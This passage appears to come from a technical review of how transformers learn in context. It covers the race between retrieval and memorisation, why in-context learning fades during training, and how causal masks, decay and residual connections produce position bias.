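Nguyen and Reddy then tested six predictions of the theory on the full one-layer network. The most demanding was the exponent relating the threshold K* to N. They trained networks with different values of N and K, and located K* for each N by fitting an S-shaped curve to the ICL accuracy. K* grew as N to the power 1.41, and the theory predicted 1.43. They had obtained ν from separate experiments on the MLP, so they did not tune it to fit this result.

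Nguyen and Reddy tested two more predictions, both about the retrieval time. They drew new items at every step, trained about 100 networks for each N, and recorded when accuracy on new items passed 95%. As the theory predicts, the median time was proportional to N and the times had a long tail. A two-layer transformer showed the same proportionality, although the derivation covers only one layer.

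In the fourth test, Nguyen and Reddy set K = 9,666, close to the threshold, and trained about 250 networks that differed only in their seeds. Most networks either learned retrieval early or had still not learned it after about 450,000 steps. The theory attributes this split to the shape of 2 ∫ c1 dt, which climbs steeply and then flattens out. A run with a favourable β0 reaches its target on the steep part, while a slightly less favourable run never reaches it. A capacity limit alone does not explain why networks of the same size, trained on the same number of items, split in this way.

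For the fifth test, Nguyen and Reddy put exactly 50 labels of each kind in every context. The other 99 labels then add up to the opposite of the right label, which cancels the faint clue in the average. In the loss, e^β becomes e^β − 1, which is 0 when β = 0, so w no longer gets a push in the right direction. As in Reddy's two-layer network when every label appeared in every context, β and w may both become positive, which leads to retrieval, or both negative, which leads to a much weaker solution. They trained at least 20 networks for each K. Far fewer learned to retrieve than with ordinary data, the threshold was much higher, and some runs got stuck at intermediate accuracies.

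The last prediction links the losses on the two evaluators. Once the network retrieves, its loss on the ICL test is about e^−w. On the IWL test there is no match to find, so the query attends to whichever item happens to resemble it most. That item's label is wrong half the time, at a cost of about w, so the average loss is w/2. This gives

IWL loss ≈ −½ log(ICL loss)

For example, when the ICL loss is 0.01, w is about 4.6 and the IWL loss is about 2.3. This IWL loss is more than three times the 0.69 of a blind guess, because the network answers confidently from an irrelevant item. The measured losses followed the formula closely, which is good evidence for the minimal model's two assumptions, since the formula depends on both.

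All six tests used the same kind of data, and all but one check used the same small network. Nguyen and Reddy expect the theory to fail when the context is too long for the number of dimensions, because some mismatched items will then resemble the query too closely. With D = 63, the closest of 99 mismatches has a dot product of about 0.3 on average, whereas the theory assumes 0. Nguyen and Reddy also leave open the possibility that capacity sets the threshold in other networks.

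### Why retrieval fades in this model

Nguyen and Reddy also used the minimal model to explain transience. Once the network can retrieve, its loss is approximately

loss ≈ c3 e^−w + λw²/2

Here c3 measures how much the MLP has still to memorise. It starts near 1 and falls towards 0. The second term is a penalty on large values of w, of the kind that researchers routinely add to keep weights small, and λ sets its strength. The loss is lowest where

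w e^w = c3/λ

The MLP keeps memorising after retrieval has developed, but very slowly, because the factor e^−w shrinks its gradient. As c3 falls, retrieval contributes less and the penalty pulls w down. With λ = 0.001, the best value of w is about 5.2 when c3 is 1, about 3.4 when c3 is 0.1, and about 0.6 when c3 is 0.001, by which point retrieval has largely faded. With no penalty, w keeps growing and retrieval never fades.

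In the full network, retrieval faded when Nguyen and Reddy penalised the attention weights more heavily than the MLP weights, and a stronger penalty on attention made it fade sooner. This set-up is unusual, and they note that penalising all the weights in a larger transformer affects both circuits at once, so the net effect is hard to predict. The assumption of independence also excludes a rival account of transience in which the two strategies share parts of their circuits.

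### The same race with Markov chains

*Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* examines whether a race also decides the outcome in a two-layer transformer with an MLP in each layer. It uses a task from *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning* (Park, Lubana and colleagues, 2024). The training sequences come from K Markov chains, random processes in which the next state depends only on the current one. Each chain has ten states and its own transition probabilities. The network must predict the next state.

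Memorising means something different in this task, because it also requires the context. The network has to work out which of the K chains produced the sequence before it can recall that chain's table from its weights. A generalising network relies only on what it can count in the sequence. Each strategy comes in two versions:

| | From single states | From pairs of neighbouring states |
|---|---|---|
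| Generalising | predicts each state as often as it has occurred | predicts the states that have followed the current one |
| Memorising | identifies the chain by how often each state occurs | identifies the chain by its transitions |

The researchers traced a circuit for each version by cutting one connection at a time. Generalising from pairs relies on an induction head, while memorising from pairs relies on a different circuit. In that circuit, the first layer encodes each pair of neighbouring states, the second attention layer averages these codes over the sequence, and the second MLP uses the average to select a table. When the researchers replaced this average with one from another chain's sequence, the network predicted according to the other chain's table. Both pair-based circuits need the first attention layer to attend to the previous state, so they are less separate than the circuits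 in Nguyen and Reddy's model.

Every network began by generalising from single states. Networks trained on fewer than about 94 chains then memorised, while those trained on more abruptly developed an induction head, after a time that did not depend on the number of chains, K. At K = 94, the results of 64 runs formed a distribution with two peaks, as Nguyen and Reddy had also found.

Two interventions tested whether speed sets this threshold. Cutting the gradient on attention to the previous state by 90% slowed the induction head's development and roughly doubled the threshold. Giving the second MLP the identity of the current chain sped up memorisation and raised the threshold about tenfold. The first intervention is cleaner evidence for a race because it leaves the network's capacity and input unchanged. The second also removes the need to identify the chain, which is part of what the network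 would otherwise have to learn.

Changing the network's size is a less decisive test. Park and colleagues found that a network four times as wide needed 16 times as many chains before it generalised from pairs. They attribute this to faster memorisation, but a wider network also has more capacity. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) also reports that wider MLPs memorise more, and offers a third explanation, that they have a weaker bias against complex solutions. Its formula weighs the lower loss from memorising against the greater complexity of doing so, with the loss counting for more as training continues. With three fitted numbers, the formula predicts how networks behave on three tasks, including a noisy version of Nguyen and Reddy's. But it gives only one prediction for each combination of training time and diversity, so it does not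 explain why runs that differ only in their seeds split into two groups.

The Markov-chain study also found evidence of a second threshold, at about 7,000 chains, which does appear to be set by the network's capacity. Between the two thresholds, the network first generalises and later memorises. In label retrieval both strategies can bring the loss to zero, but with Markov chains memorising predicts better, because a generalising network must estimate the transition probabilities from a limited sequence. The lower loss favours the switch to memorising, whereas in Nguyen and Reddy's model retrieval fades only if there is a penalty on attention.

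The switch took longer as K grew, and the researchers estimated the second threshold by extrapolating to the K at which the switch would take infinitely long. A separate extrapolation, from the share of chains that the network memorised, gave about 5,000. Neither is direct evidence that a network above the threshold would never memorise. In a simplified version of the memorising circuit, removing one hidden layer from the MLP that recalls the tables lowered the threshold tenfold, while changing the depth of the MLP that encodes the pairs made almost no difference. The bottleneck therefore seems to be recalling the tables rather than recognising the chain.

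The race account applies to the first threshold, where speed decides whether the network ever generalises from pairs. At the second threshold, capacity seems to decide whether it can keep doing so indefinitely. Nguyen and Reddy would not have seen the second threshold, because their MLP could memorise every dataset they gave it.

Their law that retrieval time grows in proportion to N carries over less well. For Markov chains, where N is the length of the sequence, the theory predicts that the time to develop an induction head grows as N/log N when the network trains only on the last prediction of each sequence, and as N/(log N)² when it trains on all of them. Doubling N from 256 to 512 should then multiply the time by about 1.8 or 1.6, not 2. These predictions held for networks trained with plain gradient descent and a simple encoding of position. With AdamW, an optimiser widely used for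 language models, the time hardly depended on N when the network trained on every prediction. The predictions also failed with rotary position embeddings, a common way of encoding position. Nguyen and Reddy trained with plain gradient descent, and their threshold law depends on the proportional growth, so the exponent of 1.43 may not hold for networks trained the way language models are.

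## In-context learning that appears and then fades

In *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a 12-layer transformer on Omniglot images. Its in-context learning (ICL) appeared and then slowly disappeared, which they called *transience*. This happened without any penalty on the weights. Nguyen and Reddy wanted to explain this fading, and they made retrieval fade in their own network by penalising the attention weights more heavily than the MLP weights.

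### A 12-layer network stops retrieving

Singh and colleagues used the set-up from Chan and colleagues, with 1,600 characters. Chan and colleagues had already seen ICL fade when some training sequences did not contain the query's character. This is unsurprising, because retrieval cannot answer those sequences. Singh and colleagues made every sequence bursty, so that retrieval could answer all of them, and trained for up to 50 million steps. Chan and colleagues had stopped at 500,000, before ICL reached its peak. After the peak, accuracy on the ICL test declined while accuracy on the test for in-weights learning (IWL) rose slowly. The training loss kept falling, so the change could not be detected from the loss alone. Repeated data cannot explain the change, since the images can form more than 10^27 different sequences and the network hardly ever saw the same one twice.

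Extra layers made no consistent difference. Adding classes slowed the decline more than adding variety within each class. ICL lasted longer with 12,800 characters and 20 images of each than with 1,600 characters and 160 images of each. A Zipf exponent of 1 delayed both the peak and the decline, while at an exponent of 2 ICL never appeared. Singh and colleagues also replaced the images with word vectors from LLaMA, a family of language models, and grouped similar vectors into classes. ICL emerged from only some random starting points, but it faded in every run where it emerged. ICL did not fade in Reddy's two-layer network, so data that allow both strategies do not always lead to fading.

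A moderate penalty on all the weights preserved ICL most reliably. ICL held steady throughout training, while the small amount of IWL faded. With a much stronger penalty, ICL faded again. ICL also faded when only the attention layers were penalised, but penalising only the MLP layers or only the image encoder reduced the fading. Singh and colleagues suspected that memorisation was crowding out retrieval, because earlier work had located stored associations in MLP layers.

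Widening the residual stream also slowed the decline. The extra width gave no consistent benefit on data that only retrieval could solve, so it probably helped by giving the two strategies more capacity to share rather than by improving retrieval. None of these experiments identified which parts of the network the strategies competed for.

### Fixing one part while the rest learns

The method for finding those parts was clamping, from *What needs to go right for an induction head?* by Singh and colleagues. Clamping can make one part of a network perfect from the start of training or disable it throughout. Ordinary ablation disables a part only after training, so it cannot show how the other parts would have developed without it.

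The three steps of an induction head delay one another, and the training times show by how much. In a network with only one working head in its second layer, performance jumped after about 200,000 training steps. When the previous-token step was perfect from the start, the jump came after about 75,000. When the copying step was perfect as well, the network learned to match almost smoothly. More classes delayed matching but not copying, whereas more labels delayed copying but not matching.

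The same experiments showed that disabling one head at a time can understate a head's importance. Disabling the strongest of the network's eight second-layer heads lowered accuracy by only about one percentage point, because the other seven could jointly make up for its loss. When those seven were disabled instead, the network still reached 98% accuracy.

In that study, the labels changed from sequence to sequence, so memorising them could not replace ICL. In *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) kept each character's label fixed and reproduced the fading in a network small enough to analyse in detail.

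### Four tests for a two-layer network

The network has two attention layers with eight heads each and no MLPs. The data contain 20 drawings of each of 12,800 characters, and every character has its own label. Each context holds two item-label pairs, one of which belongs to the query's class.

Singh and colleagues used four evaluators. In the examples below, X, Y and Z are characters whose usual labels are 24, 25 and 31. The last X in each sequence is the query, normally a different drawing from any X before it.

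| | Example sequence | Answer counted as correct | Strategy that succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | X 24 Y 25 X | 24 | any |
| ICL test | X 0 Y 1 X | 0 | ICL |
| IWL test | Y 25 Z 31 X | 24 | IWL |
| CIWL test | Y 24 Z 31 X | 24 | CIWL or IWL |
| Flip test | X 25 Y 24 X | 25 | ICL (CIWL gives 24) |

*Context-constrained in-weights learning* (CIWL) is a hybrid strategy in which the network retrieves the query's label from its weights but can output it only if it also appears in the context. In the CIWL test, 24 appears next to the wrong character, so the network can't copy the label of a matching item. A network with an ordinary memory would pass both the IWL and CIWL tests, whereas one that relies on CIWL passes only the CIWL test. The Flip test puts the two strategies in conflict and shows which one dominates.

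For the ICL, CIWL and Flip tests, Singh and colleagues compared the network's scores for the two labels in the context, so guessing gives 50% accuracy. ICL and CIWL coexisted between about 3 million and 20 million training sequences. Early in that period, the network mostly followed the context on the Flip test. Its accuracy on that test then fell below 50% and ended at 0, which means it always gave the label it had learned in training.

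By then it scored 98.7% on the CIWL test, but it had barely learned to answer when the label was not in the context. Even in a run 16 times as long, accuracy on the IWL test reached only 0.08%, compared with 0.008% for random guessing among 12,800 labels, so the strategy that replaced retrieval was not ordinary memory.

Results from the 12-layer network had hinted at this. In an appendix to the 2023 paper, Singh and colleagues added the right label to the contexts of the IWL test, paired with a wrong item, and accuracy improved. They had not yet traced how a network could use a label in this way.

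### The first layer changes and the second stays

At the end of training, the second-layer heads of the small network attend from the query to its usual label, regardless of which item that label follows, and copy the label to the output. To check the copying, Singh and colleagues forced each head to divide its attention between the two labels in set proportions, and found that the network's answers followed the attention almost perfectly.

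This strategy needs only one layer, and a one-layer transformer learned it just as well. Yet the two-layer network relied heavily on its first layer. A second-layer head compares the query's vector with vectors called keys and copies vectors called values. Singh and colleagues removed the first layer's contribution to the query's vector, the keys and the values in turn, and measured accuracy on the CIWL test.

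| First-layer contribution removed | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| none | 98.7% |
| direct contribution to the output | 98.5% |
| input to the vector at the query's position | 95.4% |
| input to the values | 59.3% |
| input to the keys | 57.5% |

When the second layer's keys or values received no input from the first layer, the network did little better than guessing. Induction heads also need first-layer input to their keys, and this similarity exists because the same second-layer heads had acted as induction heads while ICL was strong.

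To find out which layer had changed, Singh and colleagues combined weights from different checkpoints of the same training run. They gave every earlier checkpoint the second-layer and output weights from the end of training. Except during the initial flat stretch, these hybrids used retrieval or CIWL at the same stages as the original network. When the researchers instead fixed the input and first-layer weights at one checkpoint and took the rest from later ones, behaviour stayed almost constant. The switch from ICL to CIWL had therefore taken place in the first layer.

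While ICL dominates, some first-layer heads attend from each label to the item before it, as previous-token heads do. Later, the first-layer heads attend from each label to the label itself. Singh and colleagues believe that the first layer then turns a label into a typical representation of its class. The second layer could therefore make the same comparison throughout training. Early on, it would compare the query with the item before each label, and later with the kind of item that usually has that label. They could not verify this directly, but it would explain why the second layer hardly needs to change.

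### Why retrieval appears at all

It is odd that ICL appears first if CIWL eventually replaces it. Singh and colleagues propose that CIWL makes ICL easier to learn, because a second layer learned for one strategy also works for the other.

One test of this used data that only ICL can solve, with new labels for the characters in every sequence. A network trained from scratch got stuck on a long plateau, while one with its second layer and output weights fixed at their values from the end of the standard run learned quickly. The standard network used those weights for CIWL by the end of training, but they worked for ICL as soon as the first layer learned to supply the right input.

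However, the standard run had passed through a period of ICL, so its second layer might have kept something from it. Singh and colleagues therefore trained another network on sequences that CIWL can solve and ICL cannot. They copied its second layer at various points in training, froze each copy in a new network, and trained these networks on the ICL-only data. ICL developed when the copy was taken between about 10 million and 32 million sequences into training. It did not develop with earlier or later copies, presumably because the second layer had not yet formed in the early ones and had become too specialised in the late ones.

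This is stronger evidence because these weights had never been used for ICL. It shows that CIWL *can* help ICL develop during a limited period, but not that ICL needs this help in every ordinary training run.

Moving the CIWL-trained network to the standard data early made ICL appear briefly and then fade, but ICL never appeared if the move came late. This may be why Chan and colleagues saw no ICL with few classes, where a network can learn the labels too quickly for ICL to appear.

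Singh and colleagues also blocked the first layer from attending to the previous token throughout training. This prevented ICL, but CIWL developed on much the same schedule, so ICL is not a necessary step towards CIWL. To test whether ICL emerged because the random starting weights happened to contain most of a retrieval circuit, they retrained from the same weights without the three first-layer heads that had mattered most for ICL in the standard run. ICL still emerged, though slightly later, which ruled out that explanation.

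### A model with shared and contested parts

Singh and colleagues call this mixture of cooperation and competition "strategy coopetition". To see whether it could produce transience by itself, they extended their earlier toy problem, in which three vectors must multiply to give a target, to four vectors:

- a stands for the first layer in its previous-token role.
- d stands for the first layer in its CIWL role.
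- b and c stand for the parts of the second layer that both strategies use.

With capital letters for the target values, the errors of the two strategies are

R = ‖A⊗B⊗C − a⊗b⊗c‖² for ICL

M = ‖D⊗B⊗C − d⊗b⊗c‖² for CIWL

where ⊗ multiplies every entry of one vector by every entry of the next, and ‖ ‖² adds up the squares of the results. The whole loss is

loss = (R + μ) × M + α‖a⊗d‖²

The last term penalizes keeping both a and d, as if the two roles competed for the same heads. A positive μ gives CIWL a lasting advantage. Either strategy can bring the product (R + μ) × M to zero when μ is 0, but only CIWL can when μ is positive, because μ × M remains even when R is 0.

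When ICL is perfect and CIWL is absent, a, b and c have reached their targets, d is 0, and the loss is μM. Moving d slightly towards D lowers M in proportion to the size of the move, while the competition term rises only with the square of that size. For any positive μ, a small step towards CIWL therefore reduces the loss, so training cannot end with ICL alone. If μ = 0, the loss is already zero and nothing pushes d away from 0.

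In the simulations, a, b and c had 20 entries each and d had 160, which made CIWL slower to learn. The error of the ICL strategy first dropped, then rose as d grew and a shrank. CIWL also worsened briefly when ICL was nearly complete, an effect nobody had built into the model. Singh and colleagues then found a similar brief rise in the real network's loss on the CIWL test.

That detail is encouraging, but the main result follows from assuming that CIWL is slower but better in the long run. The model does not explain why CIWL would have this long-run advantage in a real network. It implies that ICL would last without that advantage, and ICL did last in simulations with μ = 0.

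### When the match is identical

In the image task, the preference could come from the drawings. To retrieve a label, the network has to match the query with a drawing of the same character in the context, and the two may look quite different. CIWL instead links the query to a label that never varies. Singh and colleagues therefore made the matching drawing in the context identical to the query. Each character still had 20 drawings, so CIWL was as hard as before, but ICL now only required matching identical drawings.

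In the two-layer network, ICL then persisted, and accuracy on the Flip test approached 100% instead of falling to 0. This change removed CIWL's long-term advantage but did not make retrieval necessary, because both strategies could still solve the training data.

They repeated the experiment in the 12-layer set-up from 2023, with MLPs and eight pairs per context. The three matching images were copies of the query. ICL again became dominant and showed no sign of declining. In the comparison run with ordinary matches, ICL had begun to decline but had not disappeared by the end of training, because fading takes much longer in the larger network. The experiment therefore confirms that identical matches prevent the early part of the decline, but it was too short to show whether they also prevent the complete loss of ICL.

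The two-layer results also depend on details of the network. ICL emerged with learned position vectors but not with two other common position encodings. With MLPs added and five drawings per character instead of 20, ICL faded and later came back. Singh and colleagues left MLPs out of their main analysis because possible further reversals make it hard to say which strategy the network ends up using.

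### Shared circuits or independent ones

In Nguyen and Reddy's account, the two circuits share no parts and compete only because each reduces the error left for the other to correct. Nguyen and Reddy had good evidence for this independence in their own network, but the two set-ups differ in several ways that could affect whether the circuits share parts.

| | Nguyen and Reddy | Singh and colleagues (2025) |
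|---|---|---|
| Network | one attention layer and an MLP | two attention layers, no MLP |
| Item and its label | in one token | in separate tokens |
| Match in the context | identical to the query | usually another drawing |
| Pairs in the context | 100 | 2 |
| Possible labels | 2 | 12,800 |
| What replaces ICL | IWL | CIWL |
| What the strategies compete for | remaining error | first-layer heads |

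Both accounts can be right, each about its own network. Nguyen and Reddy's network has no previous-token heads, so the first-layer competition that Singh and colleagues found could not occur in it. Its contexts also always contain an exact copy of the query. According to Singh and colleagues, ICL should then persist unless something else weakens it. This is consistent with Nguyen and Reddy having to add a penalty to make ICL fade.

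Reddy's two-layer network fits the same pattern, because two items of one class were nearly identical. Longer training might still have revealed a decline in in-context learning. Wurgaft and colleagues added noise to Nguyen and Reddy's items so that matches were no longer exact, and their transformers did move from retrieving to memorising. This change agrees with the explanation based on imperfect matches, but they also used a different architecture, so the noise may not be the cause.

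Nguyen and Reddy's tests could not have detected CIWL. With two possible labels and 100 pairs, the right label almost always appears in the context, even in their IWL test. Since a one-layer transformer can learn CIWL, their network's memory might also have depended on the label being in the context. But their minimal model, whose memory uses only the query, predicted the results well.

Singh and colleagues' account has more support for the 12-layer network. ICL faded there without a penalty, which cannot happen under Nguyen and Reddy's equations, and it did not decline when the matches were identical. Adding the right label to the context also helped, which suggests something like CIWL. But the ablations and checkpoint swaps were done on the two-layer network, so it is unknown whether the strategies share second-layer heads, or any other parts, in the 12-layer one.

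### The same curve without circuits

A rise and fall in ICL is weak evidence for either mechanism, because very different systems produce it. Wurgaft and colleagues predicted the change without looking at the network's weights. One of their tasks was to estimate the mix of coloured balls in an urn from draws. A network can do this by counting, so an induction head would not help, yet generalisation appeared and faded in this task too.

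*You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* (Turnbull and Simon, 2026) went further and used models that cannot form circuits. The task is linear regression. Each context contains pairs of an input vector x and a number y = β·x plus noise, followed by a final x whose y the model must predict. Training uses a limited set of vectors β. A memorising model picks the β from training that fits the context, while a generalising model estimates β from the pairs and can handle a new β.

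Their main model was kernel regression, which predicts by comparing a new context with the training contexts through a fixed measure of similarity. Training sets only the weight of each comparison, so the model never learns new features. It picks up simple components of the best solution before complicated ones:

1. It learns the average of the training β's and applies it to every context.
2. It learns to multiply each x by its y, add up the results and take the dot product with the final x. The sum is a rough estimate of β, and it works for new β's as well.
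3. It learns more complicated terms that depend on the particular β's in the training set. These improve its predictions for familiar β's and spoil them for new ones.

The error on new β's therefore falls and then rises. In kernel regression, the rise came too late for Turnbull and Simon to observe, so they relied on theory. They did observe it in networks with fixed random features, where the error was lowest after roughly a million training examples and was rising again by about ten million.

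Turnbull and Simon also tested the idea in 12-layer transformers, all trained on 256 β's. The third step depends on how far the set of β's departs from a Gaussian distribution, so they made the set closer to Gaussian without changing the number of β's. As the theory predicted, a partial correction delayed memorisation, and with a larger one the transformer was still generalising at the end of training.

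The same explanation may not hold for label retrieval. In the regression task, memorising gives a lower loss than generalising, and the generalising solution is roughly a simplified version of the memorising one. But retrieving a label from the context is not obviously a simplified version of recalling it from memory. A theory of fixed features also doesn't explain why exchanging one layer between checkpoints changes the strategy of the two-layer image network. Singh and colleagues base their case on those exchanges, and the resemblance between their toy model's curve and the network's adds little support.

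Even when the circuits within a network share parts, which parts they share can vary between networks. In the Markov-chain transformers of *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, the first layer keeps its role when the network switches from generalising to memorising, while the second layer changes. In the image network, the first layer changed and the second kept its function. This may be because recognising a Markov chain by its transitions still requires information about which state came before which, whereas CIWL does not use the item that precedes a label.

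## Position bias reproduced in the Gaussian retrieval task

In the experiments described so far, researchers mostly averaged accuracy over all possible positions of the matching example. But position can greatly affect a language model's accuracy. Liu and colleagues found that models answered questions well when the relevant passage was near the beginning or end of a long input, and less well when it was in the middle. They called this effect, which produces a U-shaped plot of accuracy against position, "lost in the middle". *Position bias* is the broader term for any preference for certain positions regardless of their content.

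By 2026 the effect varied widely between models and tasks. In *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on school maths problems placed in the middle or at the end of a long input, with 50 problems per condition. The rest of the input was other maths problems with worked solutions. At 64,000 tokens, five models' scores differed by no more than 6 percentage points between the two positions, while the other four lost between 32 and 94 points when the problem was in the middle. When the surrounding problems had no solutions, even the four newest models lost between 16 and 56 points.

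Many of the errors in the middle came from confusing one problem with another. In the five older models, 76% of the wrong answers in the middle matched the answer to a surrounding problem, compared with 22% at the end. The study did not test the beginning of the input, so it shows that accuracy was lower in the middle than at the end, but not that it followed a full U-shaped curve.

The effect of position varies by task. *Facts as First Class Objects* (2026) reports no loss in the middle when Claude looked up precisely identified facts about drugs, even with 97.5% of its context window full. In *MGAL* (2026), a multilingual test of long-context models, accuracy was lowest in the middle on tasks about words and paragraphs, but most models did best there when filling in a missing sentence. According to *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026),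 large models reading natural text usually do better with information near the end of the context than near the beginning.

### Why a causal mask favours early tokens

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, looked for an architectural cause of position bias and used Reddy's task to test it. Their theory starts from the *causal mask*, the rule that a token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens.

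Take three tokens that divide their attention equally among all the tokens they can see. After one layer, each token contributes a third of the last token's vector. In the second layer, the last token again averages three vectors, but the first of these still contains only the first token, and the second is already half made of it. The first token's share of the result is

1/3 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3) = 61%

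The first token contributes 61% of the last token's representation, the middle token 28%, and the last token itself 11%. After ten layers, the first token's share rises to 99.8%, because it reaches the last token both directly and through every token in between.

In general, multiplying the attention matrices of all the layers gives each token's total share. Wu and colleagues prove that, as layers are added, the first token's share approaches 100% whatever the tokens contain. The proof rests on a property of softmax, which can make an attention weight very small but never exactly zero, so no route from the first token ever closes completely. If every permitted weight is at least ε (here a minimum weight, not the within-class spread), the share of the token at position j after t further layers is at most

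C (1 − (j − 1)ε)^t

where C is a constant below 1.

This guarantee can be very weak in a network that has learned to retrieve. An induction head gives nearly all its attention to one label, which leaves tiny weights for everything else. With ε = 0.001, the upper bound on the second token's share takes about 700 layers to halve, though the actual share may fall much faster.

Other masks change the position bias. With a sliding window, each token attends only to its most recent predecessors. The first token still comes to dominate, but more slowly, because its content has to pass through intermediate tokens to reach later ones. With a prefix mask, every token can attend to all the tokens in an opening block, and the bias favors the whole block.

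### Adding a preference for recent tokens

Many models also use a position encoding that weakens attention over distance. The simplest is a decay mask, which subtracts m times the distance from each attention score. In a single layer, attention to a token x places back then falls roughly as e^(−mx).

Over several layers, content can reach the last token by many routes, stopping at different tokens on the way. The steps of any route add up to the same distance x, so every route carries the same total penalty, e^(−mx). Distant tokens have more routes, however. With t stops between start and finish, the number of routes is the binomial coefficient "t + x choose x", and the token's share is proportional to

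(t + x choose x) × e^(−mx)

up to constant factors that depend on the network's weights. The logarithm of this expression stops rising where log((t + x)/x) = m, so its peak lies at the distance

x* = t / (e^m − 1)

Strictly, t is the number of layers after the first, though Wu and colleagues treat it as the depth of the network. A single layer therefore has its peak at distance 0. With m = 0.1, the peak lies about 19 tokens back at t = 2 and about 95 back at t = 10. Raising m to 0.5 moves the t = 10 peak to about 15 tokens back. The peak thus shifts towards the beginning of the input as depth increases and towards the end as decay gets stronger.

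The formula has only one peak. When that peak falls inside the input, tokens at an intermediate distance have the largest share and those at both ends have less, the reverse of a U shape. The competition between mask and decay explains why a network might lean towards either end, but this calculation does not produce a weak middle.

Rotary position embeddings (RoPE) rotate the vectors that attention compares by an angle proportional to their positions. Wu and colleagues show that this also causes decay, though much gentler, if a model relies mainly on the slowly rotating components. Depth has an effect in the same direction.

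### Two identical items with different labels

Wu and colleagues used sequences of eight item-label pairs and settings under which Reddy's network had relied more on retrieval than on memorisation, including 2,048 classes and a burstiness of 4. They tested on new classes.

The measure of position bias compares accuracy on two sets of 10,000 sequences. In both, the same item vector appears at two positions, for example first and last, with a different label at each. The label at the first position is correct in one set, and the label at the last is correct in the other. A network with no position bias scores equally on both. The difference between the two accuracies, averaged over five training runs, measures the bias. Because the item vectors are identical, the bias can't come from one of them resembling the query more closely.

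This measures bias cleanly, but it differs from the failure that Liu and colleagues described. The network has to choose between two equally good matches, and a network that always prefers the first could still retrieve a single match from the middle without error.

In the first experiments, the right answer was equally likely to be at any position during training. In attention-only networks, adding layers strengthened the bias toward early items with every position encoding, as the theory predicts. The middle and last positions differed less from each other than either did from the first. RoPE and the decay mask both weakened the bias toward early items, the decay mask more than RoPE.

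The peak formula fits one of these results quite well. The decay was m ≈ 0.223, which gives x* ≈ 4t, and the first item was 16 tokens before the query. The formula therefore predicts a peak 4 tokens back with two layers and 20 tokens back with six, which is beyond the start of the sequence. In a variant of the task with a fixed set of item vectors, the two-layer network favored the last item over the first by about 9 percentage points, while the six-layer network favored the first.

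### How much the training data supplied

Wu and colleagues then trained two-layer networks on data in which the right answer was always in the same position. The table shows the resulting preferences, in percentage points, for networks with a causal mask. A positive number means a preference for the first position.

| Position of the answer in training | Positions compared | No position encoding | RoPE |
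|---|---|---|---|
| first | first and last | +52 | +56 |
| middle | first and middle | +23 | −54 |
| last | first and last | +20 | −56 |

With RoPE, the network learned whichever position preference the training data contained. With the causal mask alone, it favoured the first position even when the answer had always been last in training. This is the study's best evidence for a bias that comes from the architecture. Without a mask or a positional encoding, the network had no information about position, and its preferences stayed below 1 point.

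The same results are relevant to a suggestion by Kazemnejad and colleagues that a causal mask lets a network build its own position encoding. If these networks had built one, they should have been able to learn a preference for the middle or the end.

The U-shaped curve appeared when the answer was first in half of the training sequences and last in the other half. Networks with a position encoding then favoured both ends over the middle, even without a causal mask. In the fixed-vector variant, with a sinusoidal encoding (which adds a fixed pattern to the vector at each position) and no mask, the first position led the middle by 28 points and the last by 26. Adding the mask changed these leads to 30 and 25. With RoPE, adding the mask raised both leads from about 5 points to around 20. In these experiments, the shape of the curve came from the training data, while the architecture affected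 its height and tilted it slightly towards the beginning.

Wu and colleagues write that the appearance of known phenomena in their small network "validates our choice of abstraction". This claim is too strong for the U-shaped curve, because they had put the answers at the two ends and the network learned to favor those positions. The resemblance would support their explanation of language models if the text those models learn from had a similar bias. They say the position bias of natural language is unclear, but suggest that writers may tend to put important information at the beginning and end.

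Another mismatch is that the small network was slightly better at the beginning than at the end, while large models usually favour the end.

The paper reports that no U-shaped curve appears without biased training data, but one of its own results is an exception. A ten-layer network with RoPE and residual connections produced the curve after training on unbiased data, with the first position 18 points above the middle and the last 15 points above it. Some architectures can therefore produce the curve without biased data, though this happened in only one of the unbiased settings, and the theory does not explain why it happened there.

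*Attention sinks*, tokens that attract a lot of attention regardless of their meaning, are better evidence for the claim. They appeared in the small network after unbiased training. In one example, 72% of the query's second-layer attention went to the first token. With a prefix mask, sinks formed on all the prefix tokens, as expected from the theory and as Gu and colleagues had observed in language models. But a token can attract attention without the network using its content to answer, so attention sinks do not explain why a model misses a fact in the middle.

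Evidence from a real model also suggests that training affects position bias. *Revealing the Learning Dynamics of Long-Context Continual Pre-training* (2026) tracked Tencent's language model Hunyuan-A13B through further training on long texts. Initially, the model assigned low probability to the right answer when the relevant fact was about 30% to 80% of the way through an input of 16,000 to 64,000 tokens. Further training substantially reduced this weakness, so the architecture alone does not determine its size.

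### Putting the residual connections back

The theory of Wu and colleagues leaves out the *residual connection*, which nearly every transformer has, including Reddy's network. In their equations, each layer replaces a token's vector with a weighted average of other vectors. With a residual connection, the layer adds its output to the old vector instead. According to Lee's *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025), this reinforces each token with its own content after every round of mixing, so the token loses its identity more slowly.

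Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026), in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, put this component into the calculation. They replace each attention matrix A with

R = (1 − λ)I + λA

where I is the identity matrix, which leaves every token as it is, and λ is the relative weight of attention in that layer. Setting λ to 1 gives the earlier theory. The difference is easy to see in the example with three tokens and equal attention. The table shows the shares of the first, middle and last token in the last token's vector, with λ = 0.2 chosen for illustration.

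| Layers | Attention only (λ = 1) | With residual connections (λ = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 61%, 28%, 11% | 13%, 12%, 75% |
| 5 | 94%, 5%, 0% | 31%, 20%, 49% |
| 10 | 100%, 0%, 0% | 54%, 22%, 24% |
| 50 | 100%, 0%, 0% | 99%, 1%, 0% |

The calculation, which uses no training data, gives a U-shaped position bias at two, five and ten layers when it includes residual connections. The last token keeps much of its own content, the first benefits from the causal mask, and the middle token has neither advantage.

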